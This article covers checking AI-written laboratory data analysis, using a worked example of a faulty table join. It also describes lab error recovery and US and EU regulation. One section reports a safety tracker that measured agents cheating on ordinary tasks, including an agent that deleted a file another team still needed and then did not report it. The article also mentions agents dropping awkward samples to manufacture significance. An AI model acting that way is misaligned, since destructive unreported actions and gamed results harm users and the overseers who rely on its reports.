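Technologists can learn where a cell classifier tends to go wrong because it does the same task every day. This is harder with a language model that writes analysis code, because its task changes with each request. If the model works as an agent, it also runs the code and uses the output to select its next step. It may have cleaned the data, chosen the statistical test and drafted the conclusion before a scientist sees any of the work.

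### No fixed method to validate

Validation is useful because a laboratory can expect a method to keep working as it did when tested. This assumption fails for language models, because their answers vary between runs and with the wording of a request. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* notes that closed models also change unpredictably. A laboratory could test a model on 300 analyses and learn roughly how often it fails, but it still wouldn't know whether the next one was right.

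Code written by a model is more predictable than the model itself, because the same script normally gives the same output for the same data. A laboratory that runs an analysis every week can ask for the script once, validate it like any other software and keep using it, but a one-off analysis needs its own check.

Many mistakes cause no error message. A program stops if a file is missing or a command is misspelt, but it runs normally if it averages the wrong column, and the result looks as tidy as a correct one.

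An agent can also try several statistical tests in seconds. If the data contain no real effect and the agent makes ten independent comparisons, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A write-up that mentions only the significant result will look convincing. Scientists can guard against this by writing down the main comparison and the rules for excluding samples before the agent gets the data, and by keeping a log of everything it runs.

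### Checking one small dataset

Suppose a researcher grows twelve cell cultures, treats six with a drug and measures one protein in each:

Untreated: 10.1, 9.2, 11.0, 9.6, 10.5, 9.6

Treated: 11.4, 10.0, 10.9, 9.7, 11.2, 10.4

One file holds protein measurements, and another lists which cultures got the drug. The means of the two groups are 10.0 and 10.6. An agent analyses the files and reports that the drug significantly raises the protein, with a p-value of 0.007. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. The agent's p-value is wrong, even though the code ran without an error message.

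**The raw data should be read-only.** The agent should work on a copy. If it can overwrite the original files, a data-cleaning mistake may become permanent and leave later checks without reliable data to start from.

**Scientists and laboratory staff should record how the analysis was done**, including the model's name and version, the date, every prompt, the software package versions and the final code. The code matters most because the company may change or withdraw the model.

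**Reading the exclusions and joins.** A join combines two files by matching an identifier, here the culture's number. A technician had frozen three vials of each culture and given each vial its own row in the second file, so the join matched every measurement three times and turned 12 rows into 36. The statistical test treated them as 36 separate cultures. Its estimate of the uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rows, so the copies reduced it without adding information.

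| | Correct table | Table after the faulty join |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 12 | 36 |
| Difference between means | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| p-value | 0.15 | 0.007 |

The difference between the means is the same, so a bar chart of the means would look right. Counting the rows before and after the join reveals the error. The count would also catch the opposite problem, where the join drops a culture without warning because it is "T3" in one file and "T03" in the other. A line of code that stops the program if the number of rows isn't 12 is more useful here than reading the conclusion carefully.

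The researcher can **rerun everything from scratch** by running the script in an empty folder, starting from the raw files. This catches results that depend on a leftover file or a change somebody made by hand. It does not catch the duplicates, because the same code makes the same mistake. The researcher can also give the agent the original request again in a fresh session, so that it writes a new script. If the second script gives 0.15, the researcher knows to look for the step where the two scripts diverge. Getting 0.007 again is only weak reassurance.

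If the drug did nothing, it is arbitrary which cultures are labelled "treated", so the researcher can **shuffle the labels** and rerun the whole analysis many times. There are 924 ways to divide twelve cultures into two groups of six, and a sound analysis should find a "significant" difference in about 5% of them. The test does so in 50 (5%) with the correct table, but in 276 (30%) with the duplicated table. A rate that high means something must be wrong with the analysis, even if nobody yet knows what.

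The shuffling has to happen in the original file, before the join. If the agent shuffles the 36 rows instead, copies of one culture can land in different groups. A difference of 0.6 or more then turns up only about 1% of the time, so the wrong result seems confirmed. Shuffling also can't reveal a bias in the experiment itself, such as instrument drift between the two groups, because it removes that effect just as it removes a real one.

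**Recovering an effect of known size.** The researcher adds 2.0 to every treated value in a copy of the data, so the difference should be 2.6. This check misses the duplicated table, because tripling every row doesn't change the means. But suppose the script also discards any value above 12.5 as an outlier. That line is easy to overlook because no value in the real data is that high, so it has no effect. After the addition, it removes three of the six treated cultures, and the estimate is 2.0 instead of 2.6.

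Staff can check a result by repeating the analysis with an independent method. A rank test, which uses only the order of the values, gives a p-value of 0.18 on the twelve cultures. The person who runs it has to start from the original files, because a rank test on the joined table would include the same duplicates.

The drafted conclusion then needs rewriting. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 1.5, so the data do not establish that the drug raises the protein. They also don't show that the drug has no effect, but an agent asked to correct the first mistake could easily write that they do.

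### How often models fail and cheat

Models now answer simple questions correctly nearly every time, but a long analysis needs many correct answers in a row. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

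If each of 20 steps in an analysis has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. This is only a rough illustration, because agents often notice and correct their own mistakes. The questions were also harder for models than a random selection, because the team kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. One question asked how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising. Counting the points above a line on a plot is a similar task, so an agent that inspects its own charts may misread them. It is safer to have the agent calculate from the underlying numbers and have a person look at the plot.

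Agents can also reach a goal in a way the user did not want. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the cheating test has 25 scenarios. In one, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

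OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These were not laboratory tasks, so the percentages will not carry over directly to laboratory data analysis, but the gap between models is so wide that the choice of model probably matters there too. The wording of the request may also matter. An agent asked to "find a significant difference" can succeed by dropping awkward samples, but one asked to estimate the difference and its uncertainty has less to gain from dropping them.

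### Whether scientists notice

Checking has become a larger part of research as other parts have become quicker. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify output. These savings are self-reported and may not include time lost later to undiscovered errors. Most of the researchers who ran the survey worked for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell such tools, although the finding about verification does little to promote them.

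Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. On average, the academics followed up after about a third of requests by asking for a clarification, a check or a revision of the output. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

Scientists may have checked some of the two-thirds of answers without a follow-up by running the code or looking up the reference without telling the chatbot. Reading and writing also made up over half of the messages, so many requests had no analysis to check. A follow-up doesn't necessarily mean that the scientist found a mistake. To measure how often scientists notice errors, researchers would have to know which answers were wrong.

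A small example from quality control suggests that even conspicuous errors can go unnoticed and uncorrected. Westgard (2026), in *AI Slop in QC is getting out-of-control*, examined three AI-generated graphics that people had posted on LinkedIn to teach others about Levey-Jennings control charts. All three contained errors. The people who posted them had not noticed, most of the comments were positive, and nobody corrected the graphics after Westgard pointed out the mistakes. Three posts noticed by one expert are not a representative sample, and image generators change quickly. Still, errors in an analysis may be harder to notice than these were, because readers usually see only the result and not the code, where a mistake such as a faulty join would appear.

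### Models as reviewers

If people lack the time to check everything, a laboratory can give some of the checking to another model. Evidence for this comes from a preprint on medRxiv, a site for medical papers that journals have not yet reviewed. Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* reported on it in November 2026. The study extended a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers assessed three papers on clinical trials without knowing that the papers contained planted flaws, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random.

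The human reviewers found 27% of the flaws, while fifteen language models found between 53% and 96%. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 99% on more recent papers, which helps to answer the objection that the 2008 papers and their flaws may have been in the models' training data. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers. In 2008 they were writing ordinary reviews, which also have to judge whether a paper is important and clearly written, and they had no reason to expect deliberately inserted flaws. Detection rates also leave out false alarms, which somebody has to check. Even so, the weakest model found about twice as many flaws as the people did, a gap too large to dismiss. A modest conclusion is that a model's review is cheap and likely to find something, so there is little reason to skip it. Geekweek Interia's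 summary goes further and calls relying only on human reviewers dangerous and unethical.

A reviewer, whether human or model, needs the raw files and the script as well as the manuscript, because some errors don't show in the text. A careful model should notice if the paper about the twelve cultures gives 18 cultures per group in one place and six in another, but it can't find that error in the manuscript if the paper gives only the means and the p-value.

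### AutoLabs and its self-checks

AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, shows in detail what a model's checks catch and miss. It turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for a robot that dispenses liquids. This is planning, not data analysis, but it involves the same kind of silent error. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, ten times each, and compared the output with procedures written by experts.

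Some of the mistakes were in arithmetic. One experiment called for small amounts of ethylene carbonate, which the robot would dispense as a 1% solution. To reach 0.2% in 500 microlitres, a vial needs 1 microlitre of ethylene carbonate, or 100 microlitres of the solution. The weaker models treated the solution as pure, so they would add only 1 microlitre of it, a hundredth of the amount needed.

In another experiment, the agent could use a function that calculates a solution's concentration from its name. It entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", and the function returned a wrong concentration. On this experiment, the versions that used the calculation tools did worse than those without them, although the tools were meant to make the arithmetic more reliable.

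The team measured errors in the amounts by dividing the typical error by the range of the correct amounts:

normalised error = √(mean squared error) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

The best version scored about 0.03. If the correct amounts ran from 0 to 500 microlitres, that would be a typical error of 15. For the steps themselves, the team used the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's steps that were correct (precision) with the share of the experts' steps that it included (recall):

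F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best score was about 0.87. An agent would get roughly this score on a 17-step procedure if it left out two steps and added two that did not belong. The models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old now and current ones would very likely do better, so how the checks worked is of more lasting interest than the scores.

AutoLabs had two kinds of self-check. In guided checks, a model went through a list of specific points, such as whether the units were consistent and whether each heating step lasted long enough. In unguided checks, a model reviewed the whole procedure for any mistake and repeated this up to five times, until it reported none left. Guided checks brought the steps closer to the experts' procedures. Unguided checks cut the error in the amounts by 37% in one set-up and by more than half in the others, but the steps matched the experts'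 less closely.

In that last result, a model and an expert judged the same work differently. The unguided check kept splitting the addition of water into several steps, although the instructions asked for as few as possible. This was inefficient but not dangerous, because the total could still be right. The amounts probably improved partly because the unguided check always used the stronger reasoning model, even when a weaker one had written the procedure.

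Sometimes the fault was in the expert answer used as the reference. In one experiment, the order of the agent's steps had a correlation of only 0.61 with the reference, because the agent added water and ammonia last and the reference had them first. Both orders are chemically valid, and the correlation rose to 0.93 when the team accepted either.

A systems engineer who knew the robot well improved most of the results by answering the agent's questions and correcting its calculations. But the engineer overlooked a missing stirring command in one experiment, and caps and stirring rates assigned to the wrong plate in another. Three data scientists and software engineers who knew little chemistry also answered the agent's questions. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their answers led to less accurate procedures than a standard reply telling the agent to use its best judgement.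 Human help improves the results if the person knows the subject, but the study included only one such person.

Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that experts should guide the overall design while automated checks handle the details. This fits the errors they saw, though some omissions could be prevented more simply by mentioning the step in the request. The agent left out cooling the plate at the end about half the time when the request did not mention it, but almost never when it did.

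The team mostly used rule-based code for the final translation into the robot's file format, because it was more reliable than a language model. The files for four of the five experiments always loaded correctly, and those for the fifth occasionally had problems. But a file can load even if its procedure is wrong, for example if it calls for a hundredth of the right amount of ethylene carbonate. The robot carried out only the two simplest experiments.

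### When the author and the checker share a mistake

*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) quotes Gihan Panapitiya, the lead author on AutoLabs, as saying that the self-check can repeat "until the system is confident that the protocol contains no remaining errors". A model can reach that confidence on the first round even if it has misunderstood the request. The unguided checker in AutoLabs also received the entire conversation between the user and the agent, so anything misleading in it could mislead both the agent and the checker.

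Two models can be misled by the same things, just as a program and a pathologist can find the same slides difficult. Suppose an agent gets 10% of analyses wrong, and half of these errors have a cause that also misleads the checking model, such as a column labelled "dose" that actually contains the dose per kilogram. If the checker misses all of those errors and a tenth of the rest, 5.5% of analyses will be wrong and still pass. If it missed only a tenth of all errors, the figure would be 1%.

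Using a model from another company should reduce the overlap, but it won't remove it. Kelly and colleagues describe two easy questions that several models from different companies got wrong, the one about the coffee mugs and one about the colours of letters in a neon sign. The team had picked questions that models tend to fail, so these examples show that models can share mistakes, but not how often they do.

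A checker is more useful if it has different information from the author. It can write its own analysis from the raw files, without seeing the first script or its explanation, and a person can then compare the numbers. It can also compare the work with an outside record. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* describes an agent that watches a recording of a researcher at the bench and points out where the work departs from the written protocol. When the same agent writes a protocol, it starts from a video of the procedure, because the team found that AI tends to invent details when writing from general knowledge.

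Another advantage of row-count and shuffled-label tests is that they don't rely on a model to judge the analysis. The duplicated table fails both tests, however persuasive the agent's explanation of the join. A model can write these tests, but a person should confirm that they fail when they should, for instance by duplicating a few rows on purpose.

The same method can test a model used to check analysis. A laboratory can take 40 scripts it trusts, plant one fault in each of 20 of them, such as swapped labels or a wrong unit, and give all 40 to the model. It then counts the faults the model finds and the sound scripts it rejects. Twenty faults are enough to identify a poor checker, but too few to confirm that a checker is good. A model that catches all 20 could still miss about one in seven faults, by the rule of three.

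## What happens after an error is found

When a check finds a real fault, the laboratory has often already released wrong results. It has to stop releasing more, find the ones doctors or researchers have received, and repair the process without adding a new fault.

### From the alarm to a corrected report

Suppose the glucose analyser's control sample reads 5.40 mmol/L instead of 5.00. Before they know whether the alarm is real, staff hold every glucose result from that analyser, including those that software would release automatically, and send urgent samples to another machine. A false alarm causes a short delay, but if the fault is real, another hour of testing could add dozens of wrong results.

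Staff then check that the error is real. Testing a fresh bottle of control material shows whether the old one had spoiled. Measuring ten patient samples on both analysers gives stronger evidence, because a spoiled control would not make patients' blood read 8% high too. An AI tool's output can be harder to confirm. The College of American Pathologists (CAP, 2025) points out in comments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a pathologist can see whether an algorithm has marked cancer correctly. If the algorithm predicts that a prostate cancer carries a certain mutation, only a molecular test can show whether the prediction is right.

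American laboratories work under regulations named after the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). If a control fails, 42 CFR 493.1282 requires the laboratory to evaluate all patient results since the last acceptable run. If reported results turn out to be wrong, 42 CFR 493.1291 requires the laboratory to promptly tell whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report, and keep both that report and the original, which matters because a doctor may have acted on it.

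Staff can't repeat hundreds of samples at once, so they start where the error could change treatment. If glucose results were 8% too high, a reported value between 3.9 and 4.2 mmol/L means a true value below 3.9, the usual limit for low blood sugar, so staff retest those patients' samples first. Reports from 7.0 to 7.5 come next, since the true values are below the limit for diabetes. Dividing the reported values by 1.08 is accurate enough for choosing the order, but the corrected reports should contain new measurements because the bias may not have been 8% all along.

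### How far back to look

The number of results to re-examine is

results per hour × (hours from the last good point to the alarm + hours from the alarm to the hold)

Suppose an analyser reports 40 glucose results an hour, the laboratory runs a control every 8 hours, and staff stop releasing results half an hour after a failed control. If staff go back to the last control that passed, they have to re-examine 40 × 8.5, or 340 results. Running controls every 4 hours would reduce this to 180.

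But a control can pass when the analyser is already faulty. If *A* is the average number of controls before an alarm, the average number of affected results is

results per hour × [(*A* − ½) × control interval + hours from the alarm to the hold]

The half is included because a fault starts, on average, midway between two controls. The table is for the same analyser, with one control material and 3-SD limits.

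| Shift | Average controls to an alarm | Average number of affected results | Chance that the fault began before the last passing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SD (the 8% bias) | 1.2 | 240 | 16% |
| 2 SD | 6.3 | 1,900 | 84% |
| 1 SD | 44 | 13,900 | 98% |

For a large shift, 340 results are usually enough, but a laboratory that stops at the last passing control will usually miss most of the wrong results from a 2-SD shift.

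Stored samples can help narrow down when the fault began, provided the substance keeps well and the fault didn't come and go. Suppose staff suspect that a 2-SD shift began some time in the last 96 hours. They take ten samples from the midpoint, measure them again on the repaired analyser and compare the new results with the old. At ordinary glucose levels, the average difference has a scatter of about 0.045 mmol/L, so a shift of 0.20 mmol/L is easy to see. If the samples were affected, the fault began before the midpoint; if not, it began later. Six rounds of halving narrow 96 hours to an hour and a half, with 60 repeat tests instead of 3,840.

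For AI tools, the look-back can be much longer. In the earlier example, expert checks of 50 cases a week took about ten weeks to reveal that the error rate had doubled to 8%. At 200 cases a day, five days a week, the laboratory would have processed 10,000 cases in that time and got about 800 of them wrong. If a software update caused the fault, the laboratory can rerun the stored images through the previous version and have people review only the cases where the answer changed. If the stain caused it, the stored images also have the wrong colours, so rerunning them will mostly repeat the mistakes, and people have to relabel the cells or stain new slides.

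Errors made in research laboratories pass into papers and shared datasets, although there are no patients to call back. A laboratory that has kept the raw files and the script can recalculate every affected result. Even so, the A-Lab team's correction took more than two years to appear.

### Changing one thing at a time

A wrong cell count can come from the sample, the instrument, the reagent, the software version or the reviewer. To find out which, staff change one of these, keep the other four the same and see whether the error disappears.

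| Change only | How to do it | What it means if the error disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A second person labels the same images without seeing the first answer | The reviewer made or accepted the mistake |
| Software version | Run the same image files through the previous version | The update is involved |
| Instrument | Scan the same slide on another scanner | The scanner or its settings are involved |
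| Reagent | Stain a new slide of the same blood from the old bottle | The new stain is involved |
| Sample | Run another patient's blood, with a known count, through the same process | Something about the first patient's sample is involved |

Starting with the first two rows makes sense because they need only stored files. Whatever the result, staff should then put the suspect part back and check that the error returns. Otherwise they may conclude that the new scanner fixed a fault that had gone away by itself.

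Sometimes two changes cause an error together. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of cells with the old stain and the old software, 3% with only the stain changed, 2% with only the software changed, and 40% with both changed. Restoring either the old stain or the old software nearly removes the error, so staff will blame whichever one they test first. When two things changed at about the same time, the laboratory needs to test all four combinations of old and new.

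Errors seldom have only a technical cause. In the stain case, the wrong result was released partly because someone was interrupted and the system accepted a blank field. If the laboratory replaced only the stain, another result based on mislabelled cells could reach a patient in the same way. In the College of American Pathologists podcast, Richard Davis recommends restarting any interrupted task from the beginning. In a larger laboratory, a colleague who is free can take the urgent test.

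The laboratory retests the tool before putting it back into use. A few cases are enough to show that a large error has gone. If the tool still mislabelled 40% of cells, the chance of it labelling ten independent cells correctly would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But testing ten cells would probably not reveal a new error that the repair had introduced in 1% of cells. By the rule of three, ruling that out takes about 300 cases without an error. These should include types that the tool handled well before the repair, and they should come from the laboratory's own recent work, since CAP warns that standard samples sent to many laboratories may not reveal a problem with local data.

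### Locked models and updates

A locked model does not change between one approved version and the next, so investigators can use the version number to identify which software produced a result. The model's accuracy can still fall because of changes in instruments or patients, according to *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, a position statement from the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM).

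Laboratories need to retest a model after any change that could alter its input, its calculation or the use of its output. New stains, scanners and image-compression settings change the input. A new version of the model changes the calculation, and a new confidence threshold changes which results people see. A partial validation is enough if it covers everything the change might affect.

In its July 2026 policy report, ADLM warns that healthcare organisations may have limited information about changes to software they already use. In a letter to the US health department, CAP (2026) adds that the effects of an update can spread through linked systems. For example, an update to the program that stores images could change what the cell classifier receives, even if the classifier stayed the same. Rerunning stored cases every day will expose an unannounced change in the classifier, but the cases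 must also pass through the storage program to catch a change there. A contract that requires the vendor to announce updates is also useful. CAP wants laboratories to know before they buy a tool how often they will probably have to verify it again.

The safest way to introduce a new version is to run it alongside the old one, which keeps supplying the patients' results. Suppose the two versions label 1,000 cases and disagree on 30. An expert who doesn't know which version gave which answer finds the new one right in 20 of these and the old one in 10. If the versions were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. The laboratory should also examine the ten cases that got worse. If eight of them are missed blasts, it should refuse the update even though the total improved. Since both versions can make the same mistake, the expert should check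 some of the 970 agreements too.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets it make certain future changes without a new submission. According to CAP, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. CAP supported the concept when the FDA published its draft guidance, but urged the agency not to let the burden of monitoring fall on pathologists. Some of it probably will anyway, because even if an update works on the manufacturer's test data, only the laboratory can test it with its own stain and scanner.

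### Can a laboratory use a model that keeps learning?

Some models retrain themselves on new cases while in use. Alexis Carter, the host of the College of American Pathologists podcast, says laboratories cannot really use them under the existing federal law, CLIA. CLIA requires validation before use, so in Carter's view a laboratory has to test a model, lock it, and repeat the process for every update.

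This is a reasonable inference, but the rule contains no such ban, and ADLM notes that the CLIA regulations do not explicitly address AI. The podcast also includes a disclaimer that it is not legal advice.

Other statements treat adaptive tools as something a laboratory might use. CAP asks developers to disclose whether a tool is static or adaptive, and wants information from change control plans for devices that learn from real-world data. In comments to the FDA, ADLM suggests that regular samples from an outside organiser could be especially useful for tools that adapt over time. These statements are only weak evidence that CLIA permits continuous learning, because neither organisation argues that it does, but neither treats the question as settled.

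Whether a model that keeps learning satisfies the rule depends on how it learns. If it changes after every case, the version that classifies a patient's cells is not the one the laboratory tested, which does not seem to satisfy the rule. If it learns in the background and the laboratory uses only a tested monthly version, that version is locked for the month, which fits Carter's procedure. Daily updates would be possible in principle, but the laboratory would need about 300 new labelled cases a day to rule out an error rate above 1% each time.

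### Who answers for a wrong result

The director of an American clinical laboratory is responsible for the quality of its results, even after delegating the work. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits over 8,300 laboratories, requires directors to ensure that staff have validated or verified new methods, including AI, before using them on patients. The manufacturer answers to the FDA for the device, and the reviewer answers to the director for following the procedure.

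Responsibility for handling errors is less clear when a hospital's IT department, a research group or a vendor runs the AI tool. ADLM reports that healthcare organisations are unsure who should investigate failures and who should decide to withdraw a tool. A hospital can settle much of this in advance by naming one person with the authority to switch the tool off.

Legal liability is harder to settle. CAP argues that physicians should not bear sole liability for harm from a model's design or updates, because developers know more about how it works. CAP has an interest in this because it represents pathologists, but its argument is sound. It is fair to hold a laboratory director responsible for using a stain that nobody tested with the software, but much less fair to blame the director for an update that the vendor never announced. Reviewers have a similar defence if the laboratory gave them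 ten seconds a slide and no way to see the raw data.

### Proposals to change the American rules

The CLIA regulations have changed little since 1992. On July 16, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers them, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked the public how to update them. The agencies asked how laboratories use AI to interpret results and how they verify software, image quality and monitors, according to *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Comments closed on September 14. The request changes no rules, and the firm expects any formal proposals on specific topics within one to three years.

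The main professional bodies disagree about how much needs to change. ADLM wants Congress to extend CLIA explicitly to AI, with stricter oversight for riskier tools, and wants federal agencies to define the duties of laboratories and developers. In its reply to the request, ADLM (2026) recommends holding AI tools to the same validation and monitoring standards as other tests.

In *CLIA’s future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026), CAP takes the opposite view on new rules. It calls CLIA an adequate baseline, asks regulators to keep the rules neutral about technology, and opposes extending them to areas such as breath tests. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP, 2026) is somewhere in between, wanting CLIA to stay flexible but also to require proof that a laboratory's own tests are clinically meaningful. AMP thinks CMS could make many of its proposed changes without a new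 law.

Despite their differences, ADLM and CAP both want to build on laboratories' existing quality systems and want vendors to share more information. CAP states that laboratories cannot adequately validate or monitor an AI system if the vendor withholds essential information as proprietary. This problem is the best argument for change, because CLIA places its duties on laboratories but gives them no obvious way to make a software company disclose an update.

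The agencies also asked about companies that analyse data or images but never handle a sample. Epstein Becker Green says the general view is that CLIA does not cover them. *Tying Together* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026) reports that CMS relied on a similar view in July 2026 when it proposed removing ten software-based tests from the laboratory fee schedule. ADLM asked CMS to withdraw the provision or first specify how such companies would validate and monitor their analyses. AABB (2026), an association for blood banking and related fields, wanted CMS to finish its CLIA inquiry before changing the payments. If a company outside CLIA misreads a slide, the duty to trace and correct affected results may not apply to that company.

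A bill in Congress, the Enhancing CLIA Act, would create a public database on the performance and validation of tests that laboratories develop themselves, according to ASCP's *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026). Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026), a summary written largely by AI, adds that the bill would require reports of serious test errors. If so, laboratories could learn to avoid each other's mistakes.

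Regulation could also become looser. The pathologist Sundling (2026) reports in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* that CMS is expected to follow its request with a deregulatory proposal. CMS has already proposed dropping the board certification requirement for doctoral scientists who direct laboratories doing complex tests, a change ADLM (2026) opposes. This would remove one check on the people who approve AI tools, though directors without certification could still be competent.

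### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are sensible, but the experiments with warnings suggest that awareness of automation bias is only a modest safeguard.

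The EU AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, and the duty to give staff sufficient AI training has applied since February 2, 2025. As passed, the Act's duties for high-risk AI apply to AI in regulated products, such as diagnostic devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028, so laboratories should check whether the date has changed before planning around it.

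Which laboratory software counts as high-risk is also uncertain. *EU AI Act* (Adler, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025), an opinion paper for the German Society for Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine, explains that the category covers diagnostic AI products that need assessment by an outside body. Under certain conditions, European guidance excludes systems that a laboratory builds for its own use. A hospital could therefore escape the oversight duty by building a model itself, even if the same model would be high-risk when bought from a company.

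Software based on fixed rules probably falls outside the Act. Adler and colleagues cite a Commission guideline that excludes systems following rules "defined solely by natural persons", a description that would fit most autoverification. The guideline is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Some cases are unclear, such as the Beijing hospital's limit ranges, which people chose but calculated from earlier patients' results.

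What the Act covers does not match the risk to patients. In Europe, it would probably apply to the Thai hospital's trained model but not to its fixed rules, which wrongly released more than twice as many blood counts as the model. A laboratory that wants to protect its patients should oversee both in the same way.

The Act also leaves open who pays when a patient is harmed. Adler and colleagues note that the Act gives patients no separate right to sue the user of an AI system, and that the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. In Germany, a patient would have to rely on ordinary contract and negligence law. The laboratory's records of who tested the tool, who approved each update and who reviewed the result would then be important evidence.
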